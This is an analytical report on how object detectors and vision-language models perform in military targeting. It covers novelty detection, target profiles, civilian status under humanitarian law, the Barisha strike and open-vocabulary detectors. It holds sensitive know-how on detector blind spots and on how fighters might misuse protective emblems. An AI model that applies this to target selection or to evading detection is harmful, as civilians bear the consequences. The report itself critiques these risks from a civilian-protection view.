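Research on surveillance video shows how arbitrary "normal" can be. In a common test collection from the University of California, San Diego, a person riding a bicycle counts as an anomaly. *Any-Shot Sequential Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2020) changed the test so that cycling was normal but rare in the training data, which reversed the correct answer for the same cyclists. It measured how quickly different methods adapted when they received a few frames of cycling. Ten frames cover less than a second of video, so an operator could correct this kind of false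 alarm with little effort, provided the method can learn from so few frames.

*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares methods trained with a little more information, a label on each video for whether something abnormal happens but not when. One method, AR-Net, had an AUROC of 80.6% on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.207. The second figure is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over settings that find increasing shares of the anomalies. The two figures differ so much because most of the footage is normal.

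AR-Net had an average precision-recall area of 0.430 over four collections, the best of the models that used the same basic video features. Its results on individual collections ranged from 0.207 to 0.658, so a good result in one setting does not carry over to another.

A flag from any of these methods means only that something is unusual. The event could be an assault, a traffic accident or civilians fleeing, so an analyst has to watch the video and decide.

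### SAIL-ON and the levels of novelty

DARPA (2019) announced a programme to study novelty more broadly, the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). In the programme, a situation is novel if it violates an assumption in a system's model of the world, according to *NovPhy* (2023). *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes how some teams built software that generated novel situations, and others built agents that had to detect each novelty, identify its type and adapt to it.

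A working group sorted novelties into eight levels. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the levels with a simulated mission in which an AI agent flies a fighter jet against an ammunition store guarded by two missile launchers.

| Level | What is new | Example from the simulated mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without goals of their own | A civilian town stands near the target |
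| 2. Agents | People or machines with goals | A launcher's missiles have a longer range |
| 3. Actions | What an agent can do | A fixed launcher becomes mobile |
| 4. Relations | How things stand to one another | A launcher is closer to a no-fire area |
| 5. Interactions | How things behave towards one another | A mobile launcher approaches the jet |
| 6. Rules | Constraints on everyone | All orders to fire take effect after a delay |
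| 7. Goals | What an agent is trying to do | The launchers hunt the jet and stop guarding the store |
| 8. Events | Changes that no agent in the scenario causes | An enemy fighter appears partway through |

Other accounts, including *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023), call level 6 "environments" and define it as a change that can affect the whole task without belonging to any one object or agent. Snow over an entire battlefield would be an example.

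Methods that reject unknown objects work at levels 1 and 2, where a new type of thing may look different. A motorcycle assault belongs mostly at levels 4 and 5. At level 7, a detector could label every launcher correctly before and after the change, because only the launchers' purpose changes.

The simulated pilot failed at level 2. The launchers' missiles shot down the jet after their range was increased. The agent did not recognise that anything had changed and kept sending aircraft, which were also destroyed. However, Chadwick and colleagues do not want agents to react to every small difference. A missile that flies 51 kilometres when the agent expects a maximum of 50 is technically novel but probably unimportant.

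Results from other parts of the programme are mixed. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an agent's results in a computer version of Monopoly. An independent evaluator ran trials of 100 games each, introduced a novelty in one game and kept it for the rest. The table shows how often the agent detected the novelty. The three types of novelty appear to match the programme's wording for level 1, which covers new classes, attributes and representations.

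| Type of novelty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class | 40% | 47% | 48% |
| New attribute | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| New representation | 52% | 32% | 32% |

The agent matched or beat its best competitor's detection rate in all nine cases, but detecting more novelties did not always mean winning more games. With hard new representations, the agent detected only 32% of the novelties and still won 82% of its games, compared with 76% when nothing was new. With hard new classes, it detected 48% but won only 29%, while the best competitor won 43%. Monopoly is also an easy test because the software doesn't have to interpret images and the ordinary rules are known exactly.

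DARPA also funded work on satellite images. In *Detecting Novel Objects and Anomalies in Marine Imagery using VIAME*, Funk, Lynch and colleagues trained a detector on 42 of xView's 60 classes and held out the other 18. A method related to OpenMax separated new objects from known ones with an AUROC of 77.5%, compared with 64.6% when using the largest softmax probability. In one image, the detector labelled a bus "small car", but the method correctly gave the bus a high novelty score. The method missed all eight helicopters and all 18 railway tank cars because the detector had not found them.

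These satellite results concern only new objects. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, notes that developers often design vision systems for a single type of novelty. For example, a system trained only to spot unusual objects may struggle with changes in lighting and viewing angle. Tematelewo proposes both a baseline system that detects a novelty, identifies its type and chooses a suitable response, and a test built from camera-trap photos of Serengeti wildlife. Even such a system could miss a new combination of familiar activities if it judged each animal separately.

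## Civilians and protected objects that have no class of their own

A detector can correctly label 12 motorcycles and 24 riders without establishing whether an army may lawfully fire on them. Manson, describing a demonstration of object detection to the Carnegie Endowment, called it "simply just identifying what is in front of you". Labels such as "person" and "truck" describe appearance, while "civilian", "combatant", "wounded" and "surrendering" are legal statuses that depend mostly on what people are doing and why.

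International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, requires armies to distinguish people they may attack from people they may not. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), summarises the rules. Armies may attack combatants, and any civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, but not other civilians or soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action. In wars against armed groups, combatant status doesn't technically exist, so whether a person is a lawful target depends on their conduct and role in the group.

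Some objects, such as tanks and weapons stores, are military by nature, and their visual class is almost enough to determine their legal status. Others become military through use, as when a command post moves into a house. The house is then a lawful target, but it may look the same from above, and "building" is the right label before and after.

### Target profiles

A weapon that selects its own targets has to replace the legal question of whether something is a lawful target with something its sensors can measure. *Target profiles*, a 2019 paper by Richard Moyes for the British campaign group Article 36, calls this substitute a target profile, meaning the set of conditions under which the system applies force.

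In the simple case of landmines, an anti-personnel mine might explode under any load above 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under any load above 150 kilograms. Designers intend the anti-personnel mine for enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat can also set it off. An automated weapon built on the five-class detector might use the profile "labelled tank, with a score above 0.5". Any tractor that the detector mislabels in this way would also fit the profile.

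Moyes argues that commanders need to know everything that fits a profile, including things nobody meant to attack. His example is a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. In an area with four armoured vehicles and 12 civilian ones, a weapon that struck one vehicle at random would have a 75% chance of hitting a civilian one. He writes that it would be wrong to test the sensor only on armoured vehicles and then tell the commander that it targets armoured vehicles. The same objection applies to any classifier tested only on its listed classes.

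Machine learning makes the profile harder to understand, because people may be unable to work out which features trigger a match, and the false matches may not look like targets to a human. Partly for this reason, Moyes (2019) proposed in a later outline that machine-learned profiles be prohibited if commanders don't know their actual characteristics. In the same outline, Moyes also supported a ban on all systems that use sensors to identify people as targets.

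Existing law doesn't clearly settle how exact a profile must be. An attack has to be directed at a "specific military objective", and SIPRI (2023) reports a dispute over whether a whole class of targets can count as one.

Maven, as publicly described, leaves the decision to attack with a person, so its labels are not target profiles in Moyes's sense. A wrong label causes harm only if somebody acts on it, but even a correct one can lead to harm, because the person who receives it still has to work out the status of whatever is in the box, sometimes within seconds.

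### The strike near Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle the military's human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The Intercept published the article with Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. The article's account of Maven's role draws on Manson's book. The attack killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and maimed their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm worker who says they were driving him home from an olive press.

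The label that Maven gave the van is not public. "Vehicle", one of the broad classes in Maven's first fielded algorithm, would have been correct, so there would have been no reason for a method that rejects unknown objects to flag it. The troops had to decide whether the people inside were hostile, and they could not have learned that from the label.

They judged the van by its movements. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the sequence from a redacted military report. The van turned towards the compound, where ground troops stood about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres before anyone tried to stop it. An aircraft then fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it. At 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. The van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres,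 so the troops could have given a warning earlier.

The military took the failure to stop as a sign of hostile intent. Its spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, said the van accelerated after the warning shots and the men later ran towards the compound without raising their hands, according to Airwars' incident record. Frightened civilians might do the same. The military found no evidence that the men were armed. A pilot had thought explosions after the first strike showed the van carried weapons, but the report could not establish what caused them.

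The military rejected Barakat's claim and maintained that the men were enemy combatants. A second review followed NPR's investigation, but the Pentagon has never released the results. Larry Lewis, a specialist in civilian harm at CNA, a US research organisation, told NPR that he would call the strike a misidentification.

It is unclear how much Maven contributed. NPR's article doesn't mention it, and describes troops watching the van before the strike. If the detection did bring the van to the commander's attention, a more capable detector would not have prevented the deaths, though one that missed the van might have. Detecting more vehicles protects civilians only if someone has the time and information to judge each one.

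The case also shows a difficulty with training a classifier to recognise hostility. If developers used the military's own records to label video of the raid, they would mark the van as hostile. The classifier would then learn to reproduce the troops' judgement, whether or not it was right.

Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's article. The summary also reports that Washington had loosened its rules for strikes, let lower-ranking commanders approve them and relied more on contractors. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside it can separate Maven's effect from the effects of these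 other changes.

The 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 168 people, may have been a different kind of error. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which found that the building stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. An outdated target file could still have listed the school as part of the base.

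### People and objects with few training images

At Barisha the system found the van. A system can also miss civilians entirely, even when "person" is on its list, if they look or move unlike the people in the training images. SIPRI's 2025 report describes a system whose training data contained no one in a wheelchair. An officer who used it to estimate how many civilians were near a target would get too low a count, and might approve an attack that the true number would have ruled out.

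An ordinary accuracy test could easily hide this. If 100 of the 10,000 people in a test set use wheelchairs, and a detector finds 40% of them but 95% of everyone else, it finds 9,445 people in all, or 94.5%. The failure lowers the overall figure by only about half a point. Developers would see it only if they reported results for wheelchair users separately, and a test set with three wheelchair users would be too small to show much.

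The need for current data grows during a war. SIPRI cites research in which the share of people with disabilities rose from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during conflict. Many disabilities aren't visible in an image, so these figures don't directly measure missed detections. But war leaves more people with amputations, prostheses and crutches, and training images taken beforehand will contain too few of them.

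A system can also mistake people with disabilities for threats. Software that analyses behaviour might classify a deaf person or someone with an intellectual disability as hostile for shouting or not responding to an order. A crutch seen from the side might resemble a rifle. Other groups face similar risks when a system relies on proxies, which are measurable signs of something it cannot observe. In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), Laura Bruun and Marta Bo of SIPRI describe a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy membership, although migrant workers commonly use them. A system that uses phone activity to detect civilians will miss people without phones.

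These arguments concern what could go wrong. The SIPRI report draws on a literature review, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases, and it gives no error rates for any deployed system. The mechanism is well supported, though, since the system in DARPA's trial missed all eight Marines. Unlike a wheelchair user, the Marines were trying to avoid detection, so the trial shows that a system with a "person" class can miss people but not how often it misses disabled civilians. Measuring that on staged video would be fairly inexpensive, and a military that did so could publish the result without revealing much about its targets.

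Protected objects pose somewhat different problems:

- An ambulance may be a purpose-built vehicle with a red cross on the roof, or a pickup truck with a mattress in the back. A detector with a "truck" class can label the pickup correctly and still leave out the only fact that matters.
- An aid convoy is several trucks, each of which may get the right label. The fact that an aid agency has told both armies about its route is in a message, not in the image.
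- An improvised shelter may be a tarpaulin over a frame or a parked trailer. xView does have a class for huts and tents, but its makers' detector scored close to zero on it, so a class on the list is no guarantee that the detector will find its members.

The xView result is a measured error, but it comes from one old detector and satellite images with 0.3-metre pixels. Drone video shows far more detail, and a current model would probably do better on both kinds of imagery.

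### Adding civilian and protected classes

Lewis, who wrote the 2016 US executive order on civilian casualties, draws a more hopeful conclusion from cases like Barisha. Lewis (2018) argued that AI could save lives in war if governments chose to use it that way. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) complain that the debate has mostly been about preventing indiscriminate AI, when militaries could also use AI to protect civilians. One of their proposals is software that recognises protected symbols such as the red cross or red crescent and alerts the operator or the chain of command (CNA executive summary, 2021).

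Others also support using technology to protect civilians. Margulies (2023), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, discusses technology that flags civilians whom planners did not expect at a target site. He adds that a US Air Force inquiry partly blamed a lack of high-resolution video for the mistaken strike in Kabul in August 2021. According to RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023), an earlier RAND study attributed the Pentagon's failures to protect civilians in part to a lack of data and technology to detect risks to them. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help militaries improve their record on protecting civilians, provided that humans remain accountable.

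Whether a new class can do this depends on whether the status has a visible sign.

| Status | Possible visible sign | Why the sign may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant | Uniform or weapon | Some fighters wear no uniform, and hunters carry rifles |
| Civilian | None that all civilians share | Ordinary clothes also suit a fighter |
| Surrendering | Raised arms | Gestures vary between cultures, and training images are scarce |
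| Wounded | Lying still | A soldier taking cover also lies still |
| Medical vehicle | Red cross or red crescent | Dirt, darkness or the viewing angle can hide it |
| House used as a command post | People coming and going | A religious gathering can look similar |

The emblem is the best candidate in the table, because people designed it to be seen and its meaning is fixed. But a cross one metre wide covers only about three by three pixels in an image like xView's, and radar does not record the colour of paint. The classifier would therefore work mainly on camera images taken from fairly close.

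"Civilian" is the worst candidate because labellers would have to decide who was a civilian, often from the image alone, and earlier assumptions could enter the labels. Moyes mentions reports that the United States treated "military-age" men as combatants when it assessed the results of drone strikes. A classifier trained on such records would learn to identify people as targets by their age and sex.

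Softmax would also force the scores to add up to one. If a classifier's only classes for people were "civilian" and "combatant", a man who showed no clear sign of either could get 0.4 for "civilian" and 0.6 for "combatant". The classifier would then label him a combatant, but the law requires an army to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt. An "unknown" output would fit this rule only if the system's users treated everyone marked "unknown" as a civilian.

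Many useful warnings do not depend on legal class. If planners believe a building is empty and a detector finds three people beside it, they should stop and look again, whatever those people's legal status. An ordinary "person" class is enough for that, and a false alarm causes a delay rather than a death. This seems the most practical of the proposals for reducing harm because it relies on something an image can show.

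### When no protected class fires

An alert may stop a bad strike, but most of the time there will be no alert, and Moyes worries that users will take its absence as permission. He considers a weapon that attacks anything matching its target profile unless it also detects, say, an ambulance nearby. Such a weapon protects only what its designers thought to encode and its sensors can recognise. Civilians would then have to make themselves recognisable, although the law presumes that they are civilians. Fighters who learned that a red cross stops the weapon from attacking would have a reason to paint one on their own trucks, which would endanger real ambulances.

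He also thinks that armies might carry out more attacks if they believed the software would avoid civilians. This could cancel the benefit. In an invented example, ten of 1,000 proposed strikes would hit an ambulance. Staff notice six through their own checks, and the other four go ahead.

| Situation | Ambulances hit |
|---|---|
| Staff checks only | 4 |
| Classifier added, which catches half of those that staff miss | 2 |
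| Same classifier, but staff rely on it and notice only two of the ten | 4 |
| Same classifier and careful staff, but twice as many strikes | 4 |

The classifier is equally accurate in the last three rows, but it halves the harm only if the staff keep checking as carefully as before and the number of strikes stays the same. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that decision-support software can degrade human judgement, partly through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Neither side offers field data on how strong that tendency is among targeting staff. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, but the secrecy about which strikes used it would make a reduction hard to detect as well.

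Moyes and CNA disagree less than they appear to. Moyes mainly objects to weapons that hold fire automatically, whereas CNA's symbol detector alerts a person. He accepts that some automatic limits could be manageable, such as one that makes a ship's missile defence stop firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. In that case, the surroundings are fairly controlled and the aircraft has a recognisable radar signature.

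He also suggests that when commanders estimate the civilian harm from an attack, they should not assume that the software will recognise and avoid civilians. A strike would have to be lawful without the classifier, which could stop attacks but not help to justify them. This rule would keep much of the benefit of CNA's proposal, but it would be difficult to enforce because nobody can easily check how much a screen with no warnings reassured an officer.

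SIPRI's experts mostly favoured a stricter limit on weapons that attack without further human approval, allowing their use only outside populated areas and only against objects that are military by nature. A detector's labels are most informative about an object's status in those cases. Somebody still has to confirm that no civilians are in the area, and a detector that was never trained on images of wheelchairs or tarpaulin shelters provides poor evidence of that.

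## Detectors that take their classes from text

An open-vocabulary detector searches for whatever classes the user types in. To add tanks covered by metal shells to an ordinary detector, a team has to collect and label images of them. With an open-vocabulary detector, an analyst who has seen one such tank can type "tank under a metal shell" and start searching the same day.

Many of these detectors build on CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has two networks, known as encoders. One turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. They learned together from about 400 million pictures with captions. For each picture in a training batch:

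loss = −log(share of its own caption among all the captions in the batch)

Reducing this loss moves a picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. A second term does the same for each caption.

A detector uses the vectors roughly like this:

1. The text encoder turns every prompt into a vector. This can happen before a flight. YOLO-World, a fast detector of this type, merges the prompt vectors into its own weights and then runs without the text encoder.
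2. The detector picks out regions of the image and turns each one into a vector.
3. The software compares every region with every prompt, usually by cosine similarity. It scales both vectors to length 1, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the result is 0.96.
4. The best-matching prompt becomes the label if its score passes a threshold.

The table shows these steps for the shelled tank, using invented similarities. These values are close together, so the software multiplies them by 100 before applying softmax.

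| Prompt | Similarity | Share with five prompts | Share with six prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.22 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |
| Armoured personnel carrier | 0.21 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |
| Truck | 0.27 | 0.990 | 0.047 |
| Car | 0.20 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Person | 0.12 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Tank under a metal shell | 0.30 | not typed in | 0.952 |

With five prompts, the detector mislabels the tank "truck", as an ordinary detector would. Adding a sixth prompt corrects the label without new training images, but only because the prompt's vector lies close to the image's. If few training captions described such vehicles, the similarity might be 0.25, and the detector would still choose "truck". The sixth prompt could also match ordinary metal sheds.

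### A list of prompts is still a list

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) argues that detectors that take their classes from text still have a closed-set problem. Their training data may include almost every kind of object, but the model compares an image only with the prompts it has been given. An object that no prompt describes is therefore an unknown object, even if the training data contained thousands of examples of it.

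One study tested six classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and seven detectors on 4,952 COCO photographs. It ran each image twice, first with all the class names in the collection and then without the names of whatever the photograph showed, so that any label in the second run was an error.

At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, 42% to 54% of the answers the classifiers gave were wrong. For LanguageBind, the best of them, this implies that it gave a listed name to about 53% of the images whose real class was not on the list. When the threshold was strict enough that 95% of the accepted answers were correct, at most 11.1% of the correct answers were kept.

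The detectors gave low scores to many of their correct boxes. A threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct boxes also kept so many wrong ones that at most 21.9% of the remaining boxes were correct. At the strict setting, the best detector kept 48.5% of its correct boxes.

Using a whole dictionary as the class list does not help, because each additional name is another chance for a wrong match. When Miller and colleagues added related nouns to the ImageNet list, the classifiers became less accurate on the original classes and worse at rejecting unknown ones.

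### Random prompts as an "unknown" class

Another idea is to add meaningless prompts and treat a match with any of them as "unknown". Miller and colleagues tried random strings, such as "braxl", and random vectors with the same average and spread as the real prompts. The table shows some of their results. The last column gives accuracy for the three classifiers and average precision for the two detectors, OV-DETR and Detic.

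| Model | Prompts added | Unknown objects given a listed name | Performance on listed classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 2,500 random words | 50,000 → 22,872 | 76.8 → 68.4 |
| SigLIP | 2,500 random vectors | 50,000 → 2,258 | 75.7 → 21.1 |
| CoCa | 2,500 random vectors | 50,000 → 49,866 | 63.4 → 63.4 |
| OV-DETR | 100 random words | 1,485,600 → 239,118 | 43.0 → 40.1 |
| Detic | 100 random vectors | 495,200 → 0 | 39.1 → 0.7 |

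(The detectors' counts are so high because they include boxes with very low scores, and several boxes can fall on one object.)

A random vector matches an image only if it lies closer to that image than every real prompt does. This almost never happened in CoCa, but in SigLIP and Detic it happened to most images, including those of listed objects. With some models, the random vectors mainly caught errors with low scores, which an ordinary threshold could have removed.

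OV-DETR had the best trade-off, but even with the random words, at the setting that kept 95% of its correct boxes, only 27.0% of the boxes it kept were correct. The researchers found no feature of the detectors' design that explained why the method worked well on one and severely degraded another, so a developer would have to test it on each model. The problem was still open when *OOVDet* (2026) proposed a new method and tested it partly on 40 COCO classes missing from the prompts.

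### From everyday photographs to overhead images

Open-vocabulary detectors now work well on everyday photographs without training on the dataset used to test them. *VL-DINO* (2026) reports an average precision of 50.0 on COCO and 38.1 on LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes.

Overhead images are much harder for these detectors. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) tested five detectors on LAE-80C, which combines images from xView and three other overhead collections and has 86,558 labelled objects in 80 classes. None of the detectors was trained on overhead images for the test.

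| Detector | Share of boxes that were correct | Share of objects found | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 31.3% | 24.7% | 8.5 |
| LLMDet | 44.1% | 7.3% | 3.4 |
| YOLOE | 36.7% | 2.0% | 65.3 |
| YOLO-World | 42.1% | 1.5% | 52.1 |
| Grounding DINO, all 80 prompts | 11.1% | 0.3% | 3.2 |

The two detectors fast enough for live video found almost nothing. Results also varied greatly between collections. LLMDet's running F1 score, which combines the two percentages in the table, was 53% on the first collection, DIOR, and fell to 12% on FAIR1M, where scenes are more crowded and the classes are more specific.

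Tsourveloudis then gave Grounding DINO only the names of classes that were in each image, one at a time. The share of objects found rose from 0.3% to 3.9%, which Tsourveloudis takes as evidence that confusion between similar names is the main obstacle. That conclusion seems too strong, because the detector still missed 96% of the objects when given all the correct names and no others. The view from above must matter a great deal too. Some objects may also have been missed because the test discarded boxes with scores below 0.35.

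Rewording the prompts did not help the detector find more objects. Putting "aerial view of" before each name raised the share of boxes that were correct from 60.4% to 92.6% but cut the share of objects found from 3.9% to 2.3%. Adding synonyms also lowered the share of objects found.

*Thermal-Det* (2026) reports that open-vocabulary detectors trained on ordinary photographs do not work reliably on thermal infrared images. The paper's detector was trained on synthetic thermal images and on unlabelled pairs of ordinary and thermal images.

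### Military vehicles

The best public test on military footage is *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026). The researchers come from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the arms makers Kongsberg and Rheinmetall, and several other European bodies. They used STORE, a collection of 3,316 video frames that show people, civilian cars and vans, and military vehicles such as the T-72. STORE is not public, so no public model can have trained on it.

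The table compares YOLO-World with RT-DETR, a detector with a fixed class list. It gives average precision (counting a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5) before and after further training on VisDrone, a civilian drone-image dataset.

| Detector | From the air | From the ground | From the air, after VisDrone | From the ground, after VisDrone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World | 15.8 | 28.3 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
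| RT-DETR | 18.7 | 29.7 | 25.8 | 21.9 |

YOLO-World's ability to read text gave it no advantage here. It scored 15.8 on the whole STORE collection, using the same stricter measure on which VL-DINO scored 50.0 on COCO. The detectors are different, so this gives only a rough idea of the gap. No detector in the study scored above 10 on this measure for small objects seen from the air. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial.

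The detectors' scores may slightly understate their practical value, because some boxes failed only because they left out the gun barrel. But the task was also easier than a real one, since the researchers merged all vehicles into one class and a detector never had to distinguish a tank from a van.

Models of this type can be good at naming a vehicle once it fills the picture. For *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) collected public photographs of 18 military vehicle types, about 50 of each. The list of prompts included every vehicle in the test. With only the names as prompts, an early CLIP model identified 31.0% correctly, and the largest recent model identified 88.5%. Guessing would give 5.6%. Another model improved from 55.6% to 93.3% after fine-tuning on 16 images per type.

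The researchers also covered parts of the images in grey. With about 80% of the picture hidden, one model lost 21.6 percentage points of accuracy when the grey formed broad vertical bars and 60.2 points when it formed thin streaks like rain. A metal shell also hides a tank in one large piece, but it may cause more errors than the bars did because it looks like a shed, whereas a grey bar resembles nothing in particular.

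### Radar

Text matching learned from photographs is almost useless on radar images. In *SARVLM*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) had models search 5,000 radar images and captions for the right match. CLIP-style models had an average success rate below 0.5% across three measures: ranking the match first, in the top five and in the top ten. Training on a new collection of more than a million radar image–caption pairs raised the average to about 30%.

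Radar training helped much less with naming military vehicles. On MSTAR's ten vehicle types, the photograph-trained model scored 48.5% and the best radar-trained model scored 60.5%, without either being trained directly on MSTAR's labels. Ma and colleagues describe these as top-five scores, which count an answer as correct if the right name is among the model's first five choices. Picking five of the ten names at random would score 50%.

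Captioned radar images are scarce, and training on too few of them can damage what a model has already learned about language. In *Preserving the Manifold*, Underwood, McKechnie and Collins (2026) connected a radar image encoder to CLIP's text encoder with a small network trained on about 50,000 captioned images. With both encoders frozen, the top-ranked label was correct for 66.3% of images in a test with eight kinds of land cover. When they also trained the text encoder, accuracy fell to 10.4%. Their tests cover forests and farmland, so they don't show whether the method would work on vehicles.

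### Describing a scene without a list

Large multimodal models, which take in images and produce text, can name an object without being given a list of classes. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) combined such models with the detector YOLO-World. The detector received a single prompt, "vehicle", and a multimodal model then named whatever was in each box. The detector often placed boxes correctly around unfamiliar objects, but with scores of only a few hundredths or thousandths, so an ordinary threshold would have removed them.

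On photographs of eight vehicle types taken from 1,000 metres, GPT-4o named 67.2% correctly without a list of possible types and 69.3% with one. Asking it to describe the vehicle before choosing from the list raised this to 73.6%. At 3,000 to 5,000 metres, the same method gave 36.4%. GPT-4o is several generations old, so current models would probably do better.

The scoring was lenient when models answered without a list of labels. Free answers rarely match the official labels word for word, so the researchers counted the word a model used most often for each type as correct. A model that consistently called one vehicle by the wrong name could therefore get credit for it.

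A model can correct a mistake by describing the object. One model first called an armoured personnel carrier in a thermal image a tank, then identified it correctly after listing its features. But a model can also describe features that aren't there. GPT-4o labelled a tank in a rain-blurred image "boat" and explained that it had a curved hull and was surrounded by water. The image came from a collection of simulated desert scenes, but an analyst who saw only the explanation would find it convincing.

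Ranasinghe and colleagues also consider these models too slow for real-time use, and suggest using them to train smaller ones. Speed matters less when images don't need immediate analysis. At a hypothetical two seconds per object, describing 100,000 detections would take about 56 hours on one machine, or under a day on three.

Some detectors generate object names themselves. *Open-Det* (2025) reports an average precision of 30.4 on LVIS without a list of names, compared with 38.1 for VL-DINO, which is given one, although the two were trained on different data.

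The documented military work with these models is research. Two of the five researchers on the GPT-4o study work for the US Army Research Laboratory, and the European Defence Fund paid for the STORE tests, but neither paper describes a system in service.

### Has the closed-set problem gone away?

Ranasinghe and colleagues argue optimistically that large models contain enough knowledge of the world to recognise new objects in new conditions without further training. The 88.5% score on military vehicles supports this, at least for types that people often photograph and caption.

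There is also good evidence for the opposing view, that the fixed list of classes has only moved. Miller and colleagues found it in the prompts, and a list can return even in systems meant to work without one. *OSDA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses multimodal models to name unfamiliar land cover in satellite images, but its prompts start from the categories of a Chinese land-use standard.

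Fine-tuning can also restrict a model that generates text to a fixed list of labels. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* describes a multimodal model that learned one fixed caption for each of 11 radar targets and captioned about 98% of test images correctly. When asked whether a vehicle was wheeled or tracked, it almost always replied with one of those captions. A version trained only on the vehicles' names sometimes produced new ones, such as "D-72", apparently by combining the names of the T-72 tank and the D7 bulldozer.

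Typed prompts, like the example clips in NIST's surprise activities test, help only from the second sighting onwards. A model that freely describes what it sees could help with the first. It might report "a metal shed on a dirt road", and an analyst who read this might wonder why the shed was moving. But nobody can read 100,000 descriptions a day, so software would have to choose which ones to show, and a search for "tank" or "armoured vehicle" would miss the shed.

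## Adding a class and retesting the system

An analyst can type a new name into an open-vocabulary detector within minutes, but these detectors still miss most objects in overhead images. Detecting a new class reliably therefore usually requires training images. Somebody has to notice the new object and collect pictures of it. Analysts then agree on a name, labellers mark the pictures, and developers retrain the detector, test it and send the new version to its users.

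If the steps happen one after another, the time from the first encounter with an object to a working class for it is the sum of the steps' delays. The table uses invented figures for the tank under its metal shell.

| Step | Assumption | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Two encounters a day, each with a 2.1% chance that somebody recognises the vehicle as new | 24 |
| Collecting | 1,000 usable images at 50 a day | 20 |
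| Naming | Analysts decide whether it is a kind of tank or a class of its own | 3 |
| Labelling | Three minutes an image, two people working six hours a day | 4 |
| Training | One run | 1 |
| Testing | New and old classes | 7 |
| Distributing | Installation in every unit | 5 |
| Total | | 64 |

Faster computers could save at most one day here, and faster labelling at most four. Collecting fewer images could save more time. A classifier of close-up photographs, described earlier, learned military vehicles well from 16 images per type, and gathering 100 would take only two days. But if the vehicle is rare and yields five usable images a day, collecting 1,000 takes 200 days.

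The delay also has to be short compared with the time a design stays in use. If crews change the design every 90 days, a class added 64 days after a design first appears is useful for 26 days.

### A delay with no upper limit

The average wait before somebody notices the vehicle is:

average wait in days = 1 / (encounters per day × chance of noticing at each encounter)

The 2.1% in the table assumes that the system marks 21% of the shelled tanks "unknown", as in the earlier rocket-launcher example, and that an analyst recognises one in ten of these flags as something new. The average wait is then about 24 days, with an 8% chance that nobody has noticed after 60. If the system never flags the vehicle and nobody looks at unmarked imagery, the chance of noticing is zero and the wait has no upper limit, however much money is spent on the later steps.

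People outside the system may be the first to notice a new kind of object. Ukrainian soldiers saw the tanks with shell-like covers from their trenches and gave them a nickname, so the delay before anyone noticed them was probably short. The delay is likely to be much longer for an object that appears only in imagery, such as a new launcher far behind the front.

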